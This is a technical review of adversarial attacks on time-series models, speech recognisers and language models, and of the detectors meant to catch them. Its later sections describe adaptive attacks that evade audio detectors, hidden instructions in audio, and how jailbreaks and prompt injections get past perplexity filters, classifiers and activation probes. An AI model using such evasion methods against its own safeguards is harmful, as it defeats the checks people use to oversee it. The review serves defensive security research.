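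Operators watch how the class probabilities change from window to window, so a single wrong answer would look like a glitch. Fink and colleagues therefore looked for a perturbation that causes a run of wrong answers. In a proof of concept on one trace, they computed a single perturbation to suppress the channeling class in windows 190 to 205. The network's answer changed to "partial well", a poorer alignment, and the probabilities moved smoothly. The rest of the trace looked the same. As in their other tests, no reading could change by more than about 12% of its channel's standard deviation. Because they tested a single example and ran no detector, the experiment shows that such an attack is possible but doesn't measure how often a defender would catch it.

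A longer perturbation helps the attacker convince operators, who distrust brief glitches, but it also gives detectors such as CUSUM more time to accumulate evidence. None of these experiments varies an attack's duration while holding its size fixed, so they don't show which effect is stronger.

The perturbation also had to look plausible across the two monitors, which respond to the same beam and tend to move together. A defender could check this correlation, and changing the channels independently would weaken it. Most of the allowed change, 10 of the 12 percentage points, was therefore common to both channels.

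Results also depend on where in the processing chain an attack enters. The system rescales each window to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then pads it with leading zeros to 630 steps. Standard attack software changes the network's input after this processing. It can therefore alter the padding or shift the mean, which no real signal could do, and a defender could detect either change with a simple check. When Fink and colleagues let the software make such changes, the network withstood the attack on only 9.5% of test windows by the software's measure. After they translated the attacks back into signals and removed those that broke the rules, the share was 76.7%. A detection rate measured on such impossible inputs would also be misleading, because it would include attacks that any consistency check could catch.

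In a recurrent network, altering one step can cause a wrong answer at another. *TEAM* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) altered earlier records of network traffic, which made a recurrent intrusion detector misjudge later, unaltered attack records. A defender who inspected only the misjudged records would find no alteration.

Position also matters to detectors that score a whole window at a time. Hojjati and Armanfard (2026), in *ARTA*, note that the score for the same disturbance can depend strongly on where it falls in the window. To make an anomaly detector less sensitive to a few time steps, they trained it together with a second network, the generator, which produces a mask M with a value between 0 and 1 for each step. The detector then receives

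x̃ₜ = Mₜxₜ + (1 − Mₜ)bₜ,

where bₜ is the sensor's average. The generator tries to raise the detector's anomaly score on normal data, the detector tries to keep it low, and a penalty on the sum of the mask values is meant to keep the disturbance brief.

The metric was VUS-PR, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds and gives some credit for alarms near the edge of an anomaly. Averaged over ten datasets, it was 0.40 for the full method, 0.30 without the penalty and 0.23 without the generator. Hojjati and Armanfard conclude that sparse disturbances make better training material. However, in the formula as printed, a mask value of 1 keeps the reading and 0 replaces it, so the penalty encourages the generator to replace more readings. Unless the code differs from the formula, the comparison does not support their conclusion. The datasets also contain ordinary anomalies, so these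 scores are not detection rates for attacks.

They also tested the trained detectors with two kinds of noise. One replaced 1% to 20% of the readings with extreme values. The other added correlated noise, in which each value was half the previous one plus a fresh random amount, with a total energy between 0.1% and 10% of the signal's. The correlated noise harmed detection far more. This fits the idea that a detector can more easily confuse smooth disturbances with real changes in the system, but the researchers did not match the two kinds of noise in size.

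In one test by Ma and colleagues, the attacker changed only 40% of the readings. This comes closer to a controlled comparison, because the perturbation scale was the same as in attacks on all readings. But their detector caught almost all the attacks of both kinds, so the test could hardly have revealed a difference between them. The sparse perturbations also probably had less total energy.

### One reading in many windows

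A forecasting model usually takes a sliding window of readings as input. If the window holds 96 hourly readings and moves forward one hour at a time, each reading appears in 96 successive windows. Most attacks treat every window as a separate input, so they may change the same noon reading inconsistently, for example from 50 to 52 in one window and from 50 to 48 in the next.

Someone who tampers with the sensor or the stored record cannot carry out such an attack, because the noon reading can have only one value. An attacker who intercepts the data before each forecast could carry it out, but a defender who keeps the previous window can compare the 95 readings that the two windows share. If the system never revises past readings, any mismatch, however small, reveals the attack, and the check never raises a false alarm.

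Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, require the attacker to choose one change pₜ for each time t and use it in every window that contains that time. They limit the change to 10% of the reading. Finding good changes is harder under this rule, since raising a reading may increase the error of one forecast and reduce that of another. Their method has three steps:

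1. Compute the gradient of the forecast error for every window.
2. For each time t, add up the gradients from all the windows that contain it.
3. Move pₜ a small step in the direction of the sum, clip it to the limit and repeat.

The full version also carries over part of the direction from earlier rounds. Su and colleagues compared it with eight existing attacks on four forecasting models. To make the older attacks satisfy the rule, they took the change for each reading from one randomly chosen window. On data from electricity transformers, the new method raised the mean squared error by 10.9% on average, compared with 6.4% for the best older attack. The random choice puts the older attacks at a disadvantage because it combines changes computed for different windows, which may counteract each other.

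All nine attacks had the same limit on how much they could change each reading, so the experiment controlled the largest allowed change. But it measured forecast error, and Su and colleagues did not test a detector. They remark that a defender could easily detect an attacker who keeps altering the same reading. If the perturbation is consistent across windows, comparing neighbouring windows will not reveal it, and the defender is left with statistical tests.

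Fink and colleagues impose the same requirement on their run of wrong answers. Their system shows why the comparison should use the original readings. It rescales each window by that window's own mean and standard deviation, so the same reading has slightly different values in neighbouring windows even without an attack.

### Shifts and stretches in time

Moving an event by one step can leave the meaning of a series intact but count as a large change by the usual measures. The series 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 contain the same spike one step apart, but the Euclidean distance between them is √2, the same as if the spike had moved further. Dynamic time warping (DTW) matches each reading in one series with a reading at the same or a nearby time in the other, keeps the matches in order, and measures the distance between the matched readings. The DTW distance between these two series is zero.

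An attacker with a DTW budget can therefore shift, stretch or compress parts of a series while using almost none of it. *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that protects anomaly detectors against such an attacker. For a given input x, the method computes a radius e and guarantees that the detector's decision is the same for every series within DTW distance e of x. The guarantee covers attempts to hide a real anomaly or provoke a false alarm. It holds with a stated confidence of 99.9%, because the calculation relies on random samples.

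The method works with any detector that gives an anomaly score:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the input 1,000 times, score each noisy copy and use the median score for the decision.
2. From the spread of these scores, compute a radius r in ordinary distance. A perturbation of energy up to r² cannot move the median across the threshold.
3. Convert r into a DTW radius.

The conversion depends on how much the series itself varies. Let Δᵢ be the largest gap between reading i and any reading within four steps of it, R = √(Σᵢ Δᵢ²), and M the largest Δᵢ. Liu and colleagues give

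e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M if r > R, and e = 0 otherwise.

For a flat series, R and M are zero, so e = r. For a series with large swings, R exceeds r and there is no guarantee, because warping alone could change the readings by more than r.

However, the formula gives too large a radius. It applies to an attacker who goes beyond the range of neighbouring readings at only one step. An attacker who spreads the excess over all the steps needs a smaller DTW distance, about r − R. For 50 readings that alternate between 0 and 0.1, with r = 1, R is 0.71 and M is 0.1, so the formula gives a radius of 0.61. Changing every 0 to 0.145 and every 0.1 to −0.045 produces a series that is 1.03 from the original in ordinary distance, beyond the reach of the guarantee in step 2, but only about 0.38 away in DTW distance. The argument supports a radius of 0.29 in this case. Both expressions are positive only when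 r exceeds R, so the problem affects how large the guarantees are and not how many inputs have one.

Across 24 combinations of detector and dataset, the share of inputs with some guarantee ranged from 11% to nearly 100%. The highest share came from a detector that had an F1 score of 0.003 on credit card data. A detector that almost never finds an anomaly can be very stable, and the guarantee applies to its wrong decisions as well as its right ones.

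Liu and colleagues also attacked the detectors directly with a DTW budget of 1.0. On one dataset, the F1 score was 0.08 without a defence and 0.95 with theirs. The guarantee does not explain this result, because the budget is well above the average radius in the main results, which was at most 0.35 even by the generous formula. The scores are also point-adjusted, so a detector gets credit for a whole anomaly if it flags any part of it. Hojjati and Armanfard criticise this practice because it can greatly inflate results.

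### Sudden and gradual onset

False satellite signals can make a vehicle miscalculate its position. A detector can check the residual, which is the difference between the distance the vehicle has moved according to the satellites and the distance according to its own speed and heading. Suppose an attacker wants to shift the reported position by 10 metres, and the residual has independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. A sudden shift produces one residual of 10 metres, or 20 standard deviations (d′ = 20), which any reasonable detector would catch. If the attacker spreads the shift evenly over 100 steps, each residual moves by only 0.1 metres and d′ is 0.1 × √100/0.5 = 2. The best detector then catches 37% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

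In general, a shift of D metres over k steps gives d′ = D/(σ√k), where σ is the standard deviation of the errors. The sudden and gradual attackers end up with the same false position, but the gradual one puts a hundredth as much energy into the residuals. Comparing sudden and gradual attacks with the same final effect therefore partly means comparing attacks of different sizes.

*High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, 2026) tested a detector on recorded spoofing attacks against a vehicle. The detector gives three recurrent networks the last ten values of the residual, its change from step to step, and the change in that change, then combines the results. Under a steady drift, the residual stays away from zero, while its changes are noticeable mainly at the start.

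On held-out drives from the main dataset, the detector missed 4.3% of attacked windows and raised false alarms on 0.9% of normal ones. With the residual alone, it missed 7.7% at almost the same false-alarm rate, so the changes add information. Longer windows did not improve detection, although in theory a longer record of a steady drift contains more evidence. F1 was 0.954 with 10 steps, 0.953 with 20 and 0.948 with 30.

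Only one recording includes the start of an attack, and it includes two. The detector raised an alarm four steps after the first attack began and three steps after the second. Its false-alarm rate on this recording was 3.2%, so if false alarms were independent, one would occur within four steps of a given moment about 15% of the time. Two quick alarms are encouraging but give only a rough idea of the delay. Sabir and colleagues call the two cases illustrative and include no sudden attacks for comparison.

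At a different location, where trees partly blocked the satellite signals, the detector missed almost no attacks but raised false alarms on 12.6% of normal windows. Its scores still separated attacked from normal windows almost perfectly (AUC 0.9999), but the threshold from the first location was too low for the second. A defender could correct the threshold with clean data from the new location.

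Evidence on gradual attacks against industrial plants comes largely from simulations. In *Grounds for Suspicion*, Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues (2021) simulated a chemical reactor in which the attacker slowly lowers the reported liquid level, so the controller keeps adding liquid. The reactor overflowed 34 hours after the attack began without the chi-squared detector raising an alarm, as would be expected of a detector without memory.

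*EPASAD* (Maurya, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) compares three kinds of attack on a simulation of the same standard chemical process. Direct-damage attacks are not concealed, stealthy attacks stay within the noise, and micro-stealthy attacks are weaker still and slowly waste material without stopping the plant. The table shows the share of attacked readings that two detectors flagged, over all sensors.

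| Attack | PASAD | EPASAD |
|---|---|---|
| Direct damage | 46.2% | 51.0% |
| Stealthy | 50.3% | 54.2% |
| Micro-stealthy | 7.5% | 17.3% |

Hiding an attack within the noise did not reduce detection. Only the micro-stealthy attacks, which also have the smallest effect, were much harder to detect. The simulations contain only two or three attacks of each kind, and the attacks differ in size as well as shape. Detection rates are low even for open attacks because counting begins when the attack starts, and the process takes time to respond.

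Recorded attacks on physical test plants also leave this question unresolved. Kreso and colleagues used recordings from two water-system testbeds but did not compare sudden with gradual attacks.

The two columns of the table allow one controlled comparison, because both detectors faced identical attacks. Each detector summarises the recent readings by a few patterns typical of normal operation and measures how far the result lies from the normal centre. PASAD draws a sphere around that centre, which allows the same deviation in every direction. EPASAD draws an ellipsoid, which allows less deviation in directions where normal data vary less, much as the covariance matrix does in the formula for d′. With this change, Maurya and colleagues more than doubled the detection of micro-stealthy attacks. A tighter boundary can also raise more false alarms. On a second dataset, from a water network,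 EPASAD's false-alarm rate was 3.7%.

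## A speech detector tested and retested

If a speech recogniser receives only the first half of an ordinary sentence, its transcript should match the start of the transcript for the whole sentence. Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) built a detector on this expectation in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*. It did well in their tests, including several adaptive ones, but failed completely when another team attacked it in almost the same way.

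### The temporal-dependency check

The detector transcribes a recording twice, once in full and once cut off after a fraction k of its length. It compares the shorter transcript with the same length of text from the start of the full one and flags the recording if they differ too much.

The main target was DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser built on a recurrent network that uses both earlier and later sounds to transcribe each moment. The attack, by Carlini and Wagner, searches for a small perturbation that makes DeepSpeech output a phrase of the attacker's choice. These are some of the transcripts:

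| Recording | Full transcript | Transcript of the first half |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | then good bye said the rats and they went home | then good bye said the raps |
| Attacked, short phrase | hey google | he is |
| Attacked, long phrase | hey google please cancel my medical appointment | he goes cancer |

For the clean recording, the two versions of the opening differ by one letter. For the short attack, the detector compares "he is" with "hey g", and neither word matches. The attacker tuned the perturbation for the whole recording, so the first half did not have to produce the start of the phrase on its own.

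With the cut at the halfway point, the detector's AUC was 0.936 on Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, and 0.930 on LibriSpeech, which comes from audiobooks. An LSTM trained to separate clean from attacked recordings reached only 0.712 and 0.645. When Pizarro and colleagues tested the detector on seven newer recognisers in four languages, its average AUC against the same attack was 0.953.

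### The first adaptive tests

Yang and colleagues then tried three attacks that use knowledge of the detector. The first perturbs only the part before the cut and succeeded on 2% of 50 recordings from each dataset. The second perturbs the two parts separately and joins them. In one example, the recognizer transcribed the parts as "this is an" and "adversarial example", but it transcribed the joined recording as "this is a quantity of people and set to work in a lift".

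The third, the combination attack, perturbs the whole recording with both transcripts in mind. It minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c·[L(f(x + δ), t) + L(f((x + δ)ₖ), tₖ)],

where t is the target phrase, tₖ its opening, (x + δ)ₖ the recording up to the cut, and L the transcription loss. The attacker can also cover several cuts at once. The table gives the detector's AUC, based on word errors, when the defender always cuts at the halfway point and when the defender picks a random cut between 20% and 80% of the length.

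| Cuts that the attacker covers | Defender cuts at 1/2 | Defender cuts at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.607 | 0.889 |
| 1/2, 2/3 | 0.633 | 0.801 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 | 0.665 | 0.785 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 | 0.701 | 0.742 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 | 0.736 | 0.734 |
| Random | 0.880 | 0.873 |

An attacker who knew the cut reduced the AUC to 0.607, or to 0.518 if the detector counted wrong characters instead of wrong words, so a fixed cut was already a weak defence. When the attacker and the detector both chose the cut at random, the AUC was 0.877 on Common Voice and 0.873 on LibriSpeech. Yang and colleagues concluded that the random version appeared robust in all cases.

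The conclusion seemed reasonable. Few papers at the time tried three adaptive attacks, and two of the three had failed in a way that fitted the theory that the parts of a recording depend on each other. The attackers also seemed competent, since their adaptive attacks on defences that round, smooth or downsample the audio had succeeded 90% to 100% of the time.

But the right-hand column of the table should have caused some doubt, because the random detector got worse with each additional cut the attacker covered. Its AUC had fallen to 0.734 by the fifth.

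### The retest

Tramèr and colleagues included this detector in their study of thirteen defences, the other twelve of which protect image classifiers. They became suspicious because the combination attack often failed even with no limit on the size of the perturbation. With no limit, an attacker could replace the recording with a clean one of somebody saying "hey google", which should pass the detector. The failures must therefore have been the fault of the attacker's search.

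Tramèr and colleagues had two guesses about what went wrong with Yang and colleagues' attack. The first was about its formula, which gives both losses the same weight c. They expected two separate weights, but their own attack also used a single weight and worked. The second was about the public code for the Carlini and Wagner attack, which is hard to debug. That code starts with a large limit on the perturbation and lowers it by 10% each time the attack fools the recogniser. Adding a second goal to this procedure makes mistakes easy. Tramèr and colleagues could not confirm this guess because Yang and colleagues had not released their attack code.

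The new attack differs from the old one mainly in its details:

1. Push the full transcript towards the target phrase.
2. Push the transcript of the shortened recording towards the start of that phrase, using as many characters as the shortened recording currently produces.
3. Do this for cuts at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 simultaneously.
4. Tighten the limit only after the recogniser outputs the full phrase and the transcripts also match exactly.

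Step 2 uses the target phrase instead of the current full transcript because the transcript is still wrong early in the search, and matching it would work against step 1.

Every attack produced the target phrase and passed the detector. Attacks built to pass at three cuts also passed at the cuts in between. Audio samples in this format can take 65,536 values. The largest change an attack made to any sample rose from a median of 41 without the detector to 46 with it, an increase of 12%, or 1 decibel (dB).

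Pizarro and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues, who also evaded the check in 2020 by preserving the temporal correlations it tests for.

### An attack without a target phrase

Attackers may not even need to know about the check. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019), in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, wanted to protect phone calls from automatic surveillance, so any wrong transcript was enough. Their attack splits the audio into components, such as frequencies, and removes the weakest ones until the recogniser makes mistakes. People can still understand the speech.

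On 266 of these recordings and 534 clean ones, the temporal-dependency check had an AUC of 0.527. The damage is probably the same whether or not the recording is cut, so the two transcripts contain similar mistakes and agree. Pizarro and colleagues later obtained AUCs between 0.72 and 0.90 for the check against this kind of attack, but they removed enough of the signal to make the recordings noticeably noisy.

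### WaveGuard

*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) transcribes a recording before and after transforming it, and raises an alarm if too many characters differ between the two transcripts. The paper tests five transformations on 100 Common Voice recordings. Three are simple: filtering out very low and very high frequencies, rounding each sample to 6 bits, and lowering the sampling rate and then restoring it.

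The other two rebuild the audio from a compressed description of speech. A Mel spectrogram records the loudness of the sound in a series of frequency bands, spaced roughly as human hearing separates them. It discards the phase (the exact alignment of the waves), so the detector must estimate it to recover a waveform. Linear predictive coding (LPC) describes each 25-millisecond stretch of audio by a filter that imitates the vocal tract, then passes random noise through that filter to produce new audio. A perturbation can affect the second transcript only if it remains after this reconstruction.

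In the adaptive attack, Hussain and colleagues pushed both transcripts towards the target phrase. They wrote differentiable versions of the more complex transformations and let the attacker know the random noise used in LPC. The table shows the AUC against the ordinary Carlini and Wagner attack, then the average largest change, on the same scale of 65,536 levels, at which the adaptive attack brought the AUC below 0.5.

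| Transformation | AUC, ordinary attack | Largest change, adaptive attack | AUC, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | – | 81 | – |
| Filtering | 1.00 | 92 | 0.45 |
| Rounding | 0.99 | 215 | 0.11 |
| Lower sampling rate | 1.00 | 342 | 0.31 |
| LPC | 1.00 | 2,167 | 0.21 |
| Mel spectrogram | 1.00 | 2,461 | 0.48 |

All five look nearly perfect against an attacker who ignores them. An attacker who takes them into account can evade filtering with about as little added noise as the temporal-dependency check, but evading the Mel spectrogram requires a perturbation 30 times as large. The peak of that noise is about 18% of the peak of the speech, which is clearly audible.

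With a limit of 500, the Mel detector still had an AUC of 0.97 and the LPC detector 0.94. But these attacks made the recogniser output the exact target phrase for only 34% and 43% of the recordings, even though changes of 81 are enough to do that for every recording when there is no detector. The search therefore failed at something the limit allowed, perhaps because trying to evade the detector interfered with trying to produce the phrase. A better search might pass both detectors with much less noise than the table suggests.

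The results for rounding show that a weak attack can make a defence look much better than it is. Yang and colleagues had also attacked DeepSpeech through a rounding defence on Common Voice, and their noise peaked at about a third of the speech's peak. Hussain and colleagues later needed only about 1.5%, even though their rounding was coarser and their attack had to work on both the original and the rounded audio.

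### DistriBlock

DistriBlock, the detector by Pizarro and colleagues that uses the recogniser's output probabilities, needs only one transcription. Its simplest version takes the median probability over all tokens at each time step, averages it over the recording, and flags values that are unusual for clean speech. On the seven recognisers, this version had an average AUC of 0.989 against the Carlini and Wagner attack, compared with 0.953 for the temporal-dependency check. When the clean recordings contained background noise, the averages fell to 0.970 and 0.933.

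The adaptive attack adds a penalty for the distance between the recording's score and the average clean score. It reduced the simple detector's accuracy to 45%, slightly worse than guessing, but it needed much louder noise. The noise's peak rose from 0.2–3% of the speech's peak to 12–59%, depending on the recogniser, an increase of 19 to 40 dB.

Pizarro and colleagues therefore added a second check, which filters noise from the recording and compares the transcripts from before and after filtering. This check distinguished the noisy attacks from clean speech with an average accuracy of 88% to 97%, depending on the version of DistriBlock under attack. They conclude that an adaptive attack is either detectable by DistriBlock or noisy enough for the second check to detect.

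This conclusion is too strong because the attacker did not know about the filter. The filter-based second check is also a form of WaveGuard, and in tests by Hussain and colleagues, adaptive attackers got past filtering more easily than any other transformation. The filters are not identical, so this one could do better, but only an attack on both checks together would show whether it does.

The second reason comes from the appendix to the DistriBlock paper, which tests the same detector against several other versions of the attack. In one, the limit on the perturbation tightened every time the attack fooled the recogniser, and DistriBlock's AUC stayed above 0.96 on all seven recognisers. In another, with the same penalty, the limit stayed fixed for the first 500 of 1,000 steps, and the AUC fell below 0.43 on all seven. Tightening the limit too early can therefore make a detector look robust,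 which is close to what Tramèr and colleagues suspected had happened with the temporal-dependency check.

Another version of the attack penalised two features of the output probabilities instead of one. On three of the seven recognisers, it reduced the AUC to between 0.44 and 0.53 with much less noise than the main attack. For one of these, a Mandarin recogniser based on wav2vec, a widely used speech network, the AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.52 with 1.5 dB of extra noise. The other two of these three required about 9 and 14 dB. On the remaining four, the AUC stayed between 0.76 and 0.87. The large amounts of noise in the main test were therefore partly due to how that attack worked.

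### Detectors for newer speech models

In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) run the same speech recogniser in three number formats, one 32-bit and two 16-bit. A perturbation tuned to one format often stops working in another, so the detector measures how much the three transcripts differ. They test the detector on four kinds of recogniser, including OpenAI's Whisper.

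Changing the format usually has little effect on clean speech. Whisper's word error rate on clear English recordings was 2.03% in all three formats. But one recurrent recogniser got 2.9% of words wrong in the 16-bit format it was trained in and 5.8% wrong in the other 16-bit format. A detector for that model would have to tolerate more disagreement between transcripts or raise more false alarms.

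The paper says that earlier detectors, including the temporal-dependency check and DistriBlock, remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks, and it tests PVP against such an attack. The attacker averages the transcription loss over all three formats. Tramèr and colleagues had used a similar average to defeat an image defence that combined models of different precision. PVP's strongest version also uses DistriBlock's entropy measure, and the paper reports that the attack needed highly perceptible noise to pass this combination. As with the other detectors, this result applies only to the attack tested.

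Audio-language models are harder to protect in this way because they answer in free text instead of transcribing. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) presents an attack that hides instructions in a recording, for example to make a voice assistant search the web or send an email. The perturbation imitates the echo of a room. The paper tested several detectors against it:

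| Detector | Result, ordinary attack |
|---|---|
| WaveGuard, adapted | AUC below 0.6 |
| Hiding some of the audio tokens and measuring the change in output | AUC 0.71–0.85 |
| Asking the model whether its answer fits the user's request | Catches 28%, with 4% false alarms |
| Comparing the model's attention to the audio and to the user's request | Catches 93%, with 98% of alarms correct |

WaveGuard did much worse here than on speech recognisers, but the two results are not exactly comparable. Free-text answers can vary even when nothing is wrong, so the adapted version compared the model's output scores instead of counting wrong characters. The paper also suggests that simple distortions don't remove a perturbation that resembles an echo.

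Only the attention detector faced an adaptive attack. Hidden instructions work by drawing the model's attention away from the user's request, and the detector relies on this, so the attacker reduced how much attention they drew. The share of attacks caught fell from 93% to 69%, and the share of alarms that were correct fell from 98% to 90%. The attack's success rate dropped by at most 10 percentage points.

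Even this result may overstate the detector's performance. With the same clean recordings and the same number of attacks, an unchanged detector would raise as many false alarms as before, and about 97% of its alarms would still be correct. That figure instead fell to 90%, which suggests that the researchers retrained the detector on the new attacks, an advantage a real defender would not have at first. The attacker also adjusted only one setting and did not use the detector's score, so a more thorough adaptive attack could do better.

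### What the extra noise is worth

A detector that an attacker can evade may still be useful if evading it makes the attack easier to detect another way. The Gaussian example gives a rough idea of how much this helps. Suppose a second detector looks for the noise itself and catches 37% of ordinary attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, which corresponds to d′ = 2. The temporal-dependency check forces the attacker to use 12% more noise. If the shape of the noise stays the same, d′ rises to 2.24 and the second detector catches 47%, which is a small gain given that the check requires transcribing every recording twice.

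The thirtyfold increase in noise given for the Mel spectrogram would make a much greater difference. A second detector with d′ = 0.1 catches about 1.3% of attacks, hardly more than its false-positive rate. Multiplying the noise by 30 raises d′ to 3 and the share of attacks caught to 75%. If the Mel spectrogram really requires that much noise, it is useful even though an attacker can get past it.

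But the measured noise levels come from particular attacks, and a better search can only lower them. For rounding, the level fell from a third of the speech's peak to 1.5% from one paper to the next. Extra noise also helps the defender only if someone or something responds to it. A person on a phone call might notice a loud hiss, but nobody may be listening when a voice assistant processes an uploaded file. The defender then depends on the second detector, and an attacker who knows about it can shape the noise to pass both detectors.

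## Filters for attacks in prompts to language models

An attack on a speech recogniser alters a genuine recording, and its size is the difference between the altered recording and the original. A prompt to a language model usually has no original to compare it with, because it was written from scratch. Two kinds of attack matter here. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material the model will process, such as an email, to make it act against the user's wishes.

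Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) argue in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that limits on size mean little for attacks in prompts, because nobody compares the prompt with a clean copy and the attacker can write as much as the model accepts. The researchers limit the attacker's computation instead. A filter has only the text, so it measures how improbable the text is or estimates what the text is meant to achieve.

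### Perplexity and windows

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The perplexity of a text of n tokens is the exponential of the mean negative log-probability per token:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)).

A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at every step. With natural logarithms, the average negative log-probability is measured in nats, and an average of 3 nats per token gives a perplexity of about 20.

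*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) points out that perplexity is the optimal statistic for separating uniformly random tokens from text that follows the model's own distribution. All random strings of a given length are equally probable, so the likelihood ratio depends only on the string's probability under the model. Attack strings found by automated search often look like random tokens, but fluent attacks follow a different distribution, so the result does not apply to them.

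Suppose a prompt has 180 ordinary tokens with an average negative log-probability of 3 nats and 20 unlikely tokens with an average of 8. The overall average is (180 × 3 + 20 × 8)/200 = 3.5 nats, so the perplexity is about 33, compared with 20 for a clean prompt. The perplexities of many harmless prompts differ by more than that. A filter that computes perplexity over a sliding window of 20 tokens gets e⁸, or about 2,980, when the window covers the unlikely tokens. In a prompt of 2,000 tokens, those 20 tokens would raise the overall perplexity only to about 21, but the window would still give 2,980.

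Checking a prompt in windows causes more false alarms, because each window is another chance for one. If each window has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and the windows are independent, a prompt with 10 windows has a 1% chance of at least one, and a prompt with 1,000 windows has a 63% chance. Short windows also vary more than long texts, since a web address or a formula can fill one. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* avoids choosing a window length by labelling individual tokens and taking their neighbours into account.

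### What perplexity filters catch

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2, a small language model, to compute the perplexity of 1,407 machine-made attack prompts and about 175,000 ordinary ones. Almost 90% of the attack prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. Some ordinary prompts had perplexities ten times as high as those of the attacks, especially short prompts and those containing code, mathematics or languages other than English. A single typo can also sharply raise the perplexity of a short text. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), changing "This film is good" to "This film is goodd" raises the perplexity from 137 to 1,045.

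Most of the harmless prompts with very high perplexity were short, while the attacks were long, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. It caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks in the test set but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, which were in ordinary prose and had ordinary perplexity.

Jain and colleagues tested one filter on whole prompts and another on windows of ten tokens, using five language models. The whole-prompt filter caught at least 99% of machine-made attacks, and the windowed filter caught practically all of them. On average, the whole-prompt filter wrongly flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions and the windowed filter 8.9%. For Guanaco, one of the five models, using windows raised this false-positive rate from 5.7% to 16.2%.

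Jain and colleagues also ran an early adaptive test, in which the attack strings had to have low perplexity. These strings almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one, and at that pass rate they worked hardly better than a plain request. Shorter strings passed the windowed filter more often, up to 32% at the best length. Jain and colleagues concluded that the filter held up because existing methods of searching for attack text were weak, and left open whether better ones would appear.

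Attacks soon became more fluent. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes low perplexity as now a practical requirement for jailbreaks, one that many methods already meet implicitly. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), one automated attack raised the highest perplexity in only 2 of 21 texts and the average perplexity in 9. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google tested a perplexity filter on planted emails. The filter worked extremely well against unreadable strings but poorly against readable instructions, so the most natural attacks were the hardest to detect, as with word substitutions.

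### Trained classifiers and activation probes

A trained classifier learns to recognise harmful content from examples, so it can catch a harmful request even when the wording is fluent. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system from the AI company Anthropic that trains its filters on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

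The false-positive rate of such a filter depends heavily on the subject. The same classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level test. Larger classifiers had fewer false positives at the same robustness, which suggests that limited knowledge of chemistry causes some of them.

A separate classifier can cost almost as much to run as the model it protects. An activation probe is far cheaper because it uses numbers that the protected model has already computed. In its simplest form, it takes the model's internal activations φₜ at token t and computes

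p(harmful) = σ(w·φₜ + b),

where σ converts any number to a probability and training sets w and b. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. They smooth the scores over neighbouring tokens so that one stray spike does not stop a harmless answer.

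On recorded jailbreak attempts, the best probe built by Cunningham and colleagues let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, with a threshold that refused 0.1% of ordinary chats. In their final system, the probe monitors all traffic and sends the most suspicious 5.5% to a larger classifier, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. Over a month of real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries, which they compare with 0.38% for the original 2025 system. But the version of the older design they tested refused only 0.073%, so less of the improvement comes from the new design than that comparison suggests.

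Concentration is also a problem when a probe has to combine its token scores into one. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on very long ones. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly program code.

| How the probe combines its token scores | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
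|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole prompt | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest scores at single tokens (five versions) | 0–1.7% | 1.9–82.1% |
| Highest average over a ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging hides a short request in a long prompt. Taking the highest single scores catches almost every long attack, but the rate of false alarms depends heavily on how the probe was built and trained. The best of the five versions flagged 1.9% of harmless long prompts and the worst flagged 82.1%. The ten-token window kept both missed attacks and false alarms low. The table does not isolate the effect of the window, because the first two probes are linear and the others are small neural networks. But an attention probe, which learns how to weight the tokens in its average, missed 88% of the long attacks, so a more complex network alone does not solve the problem.

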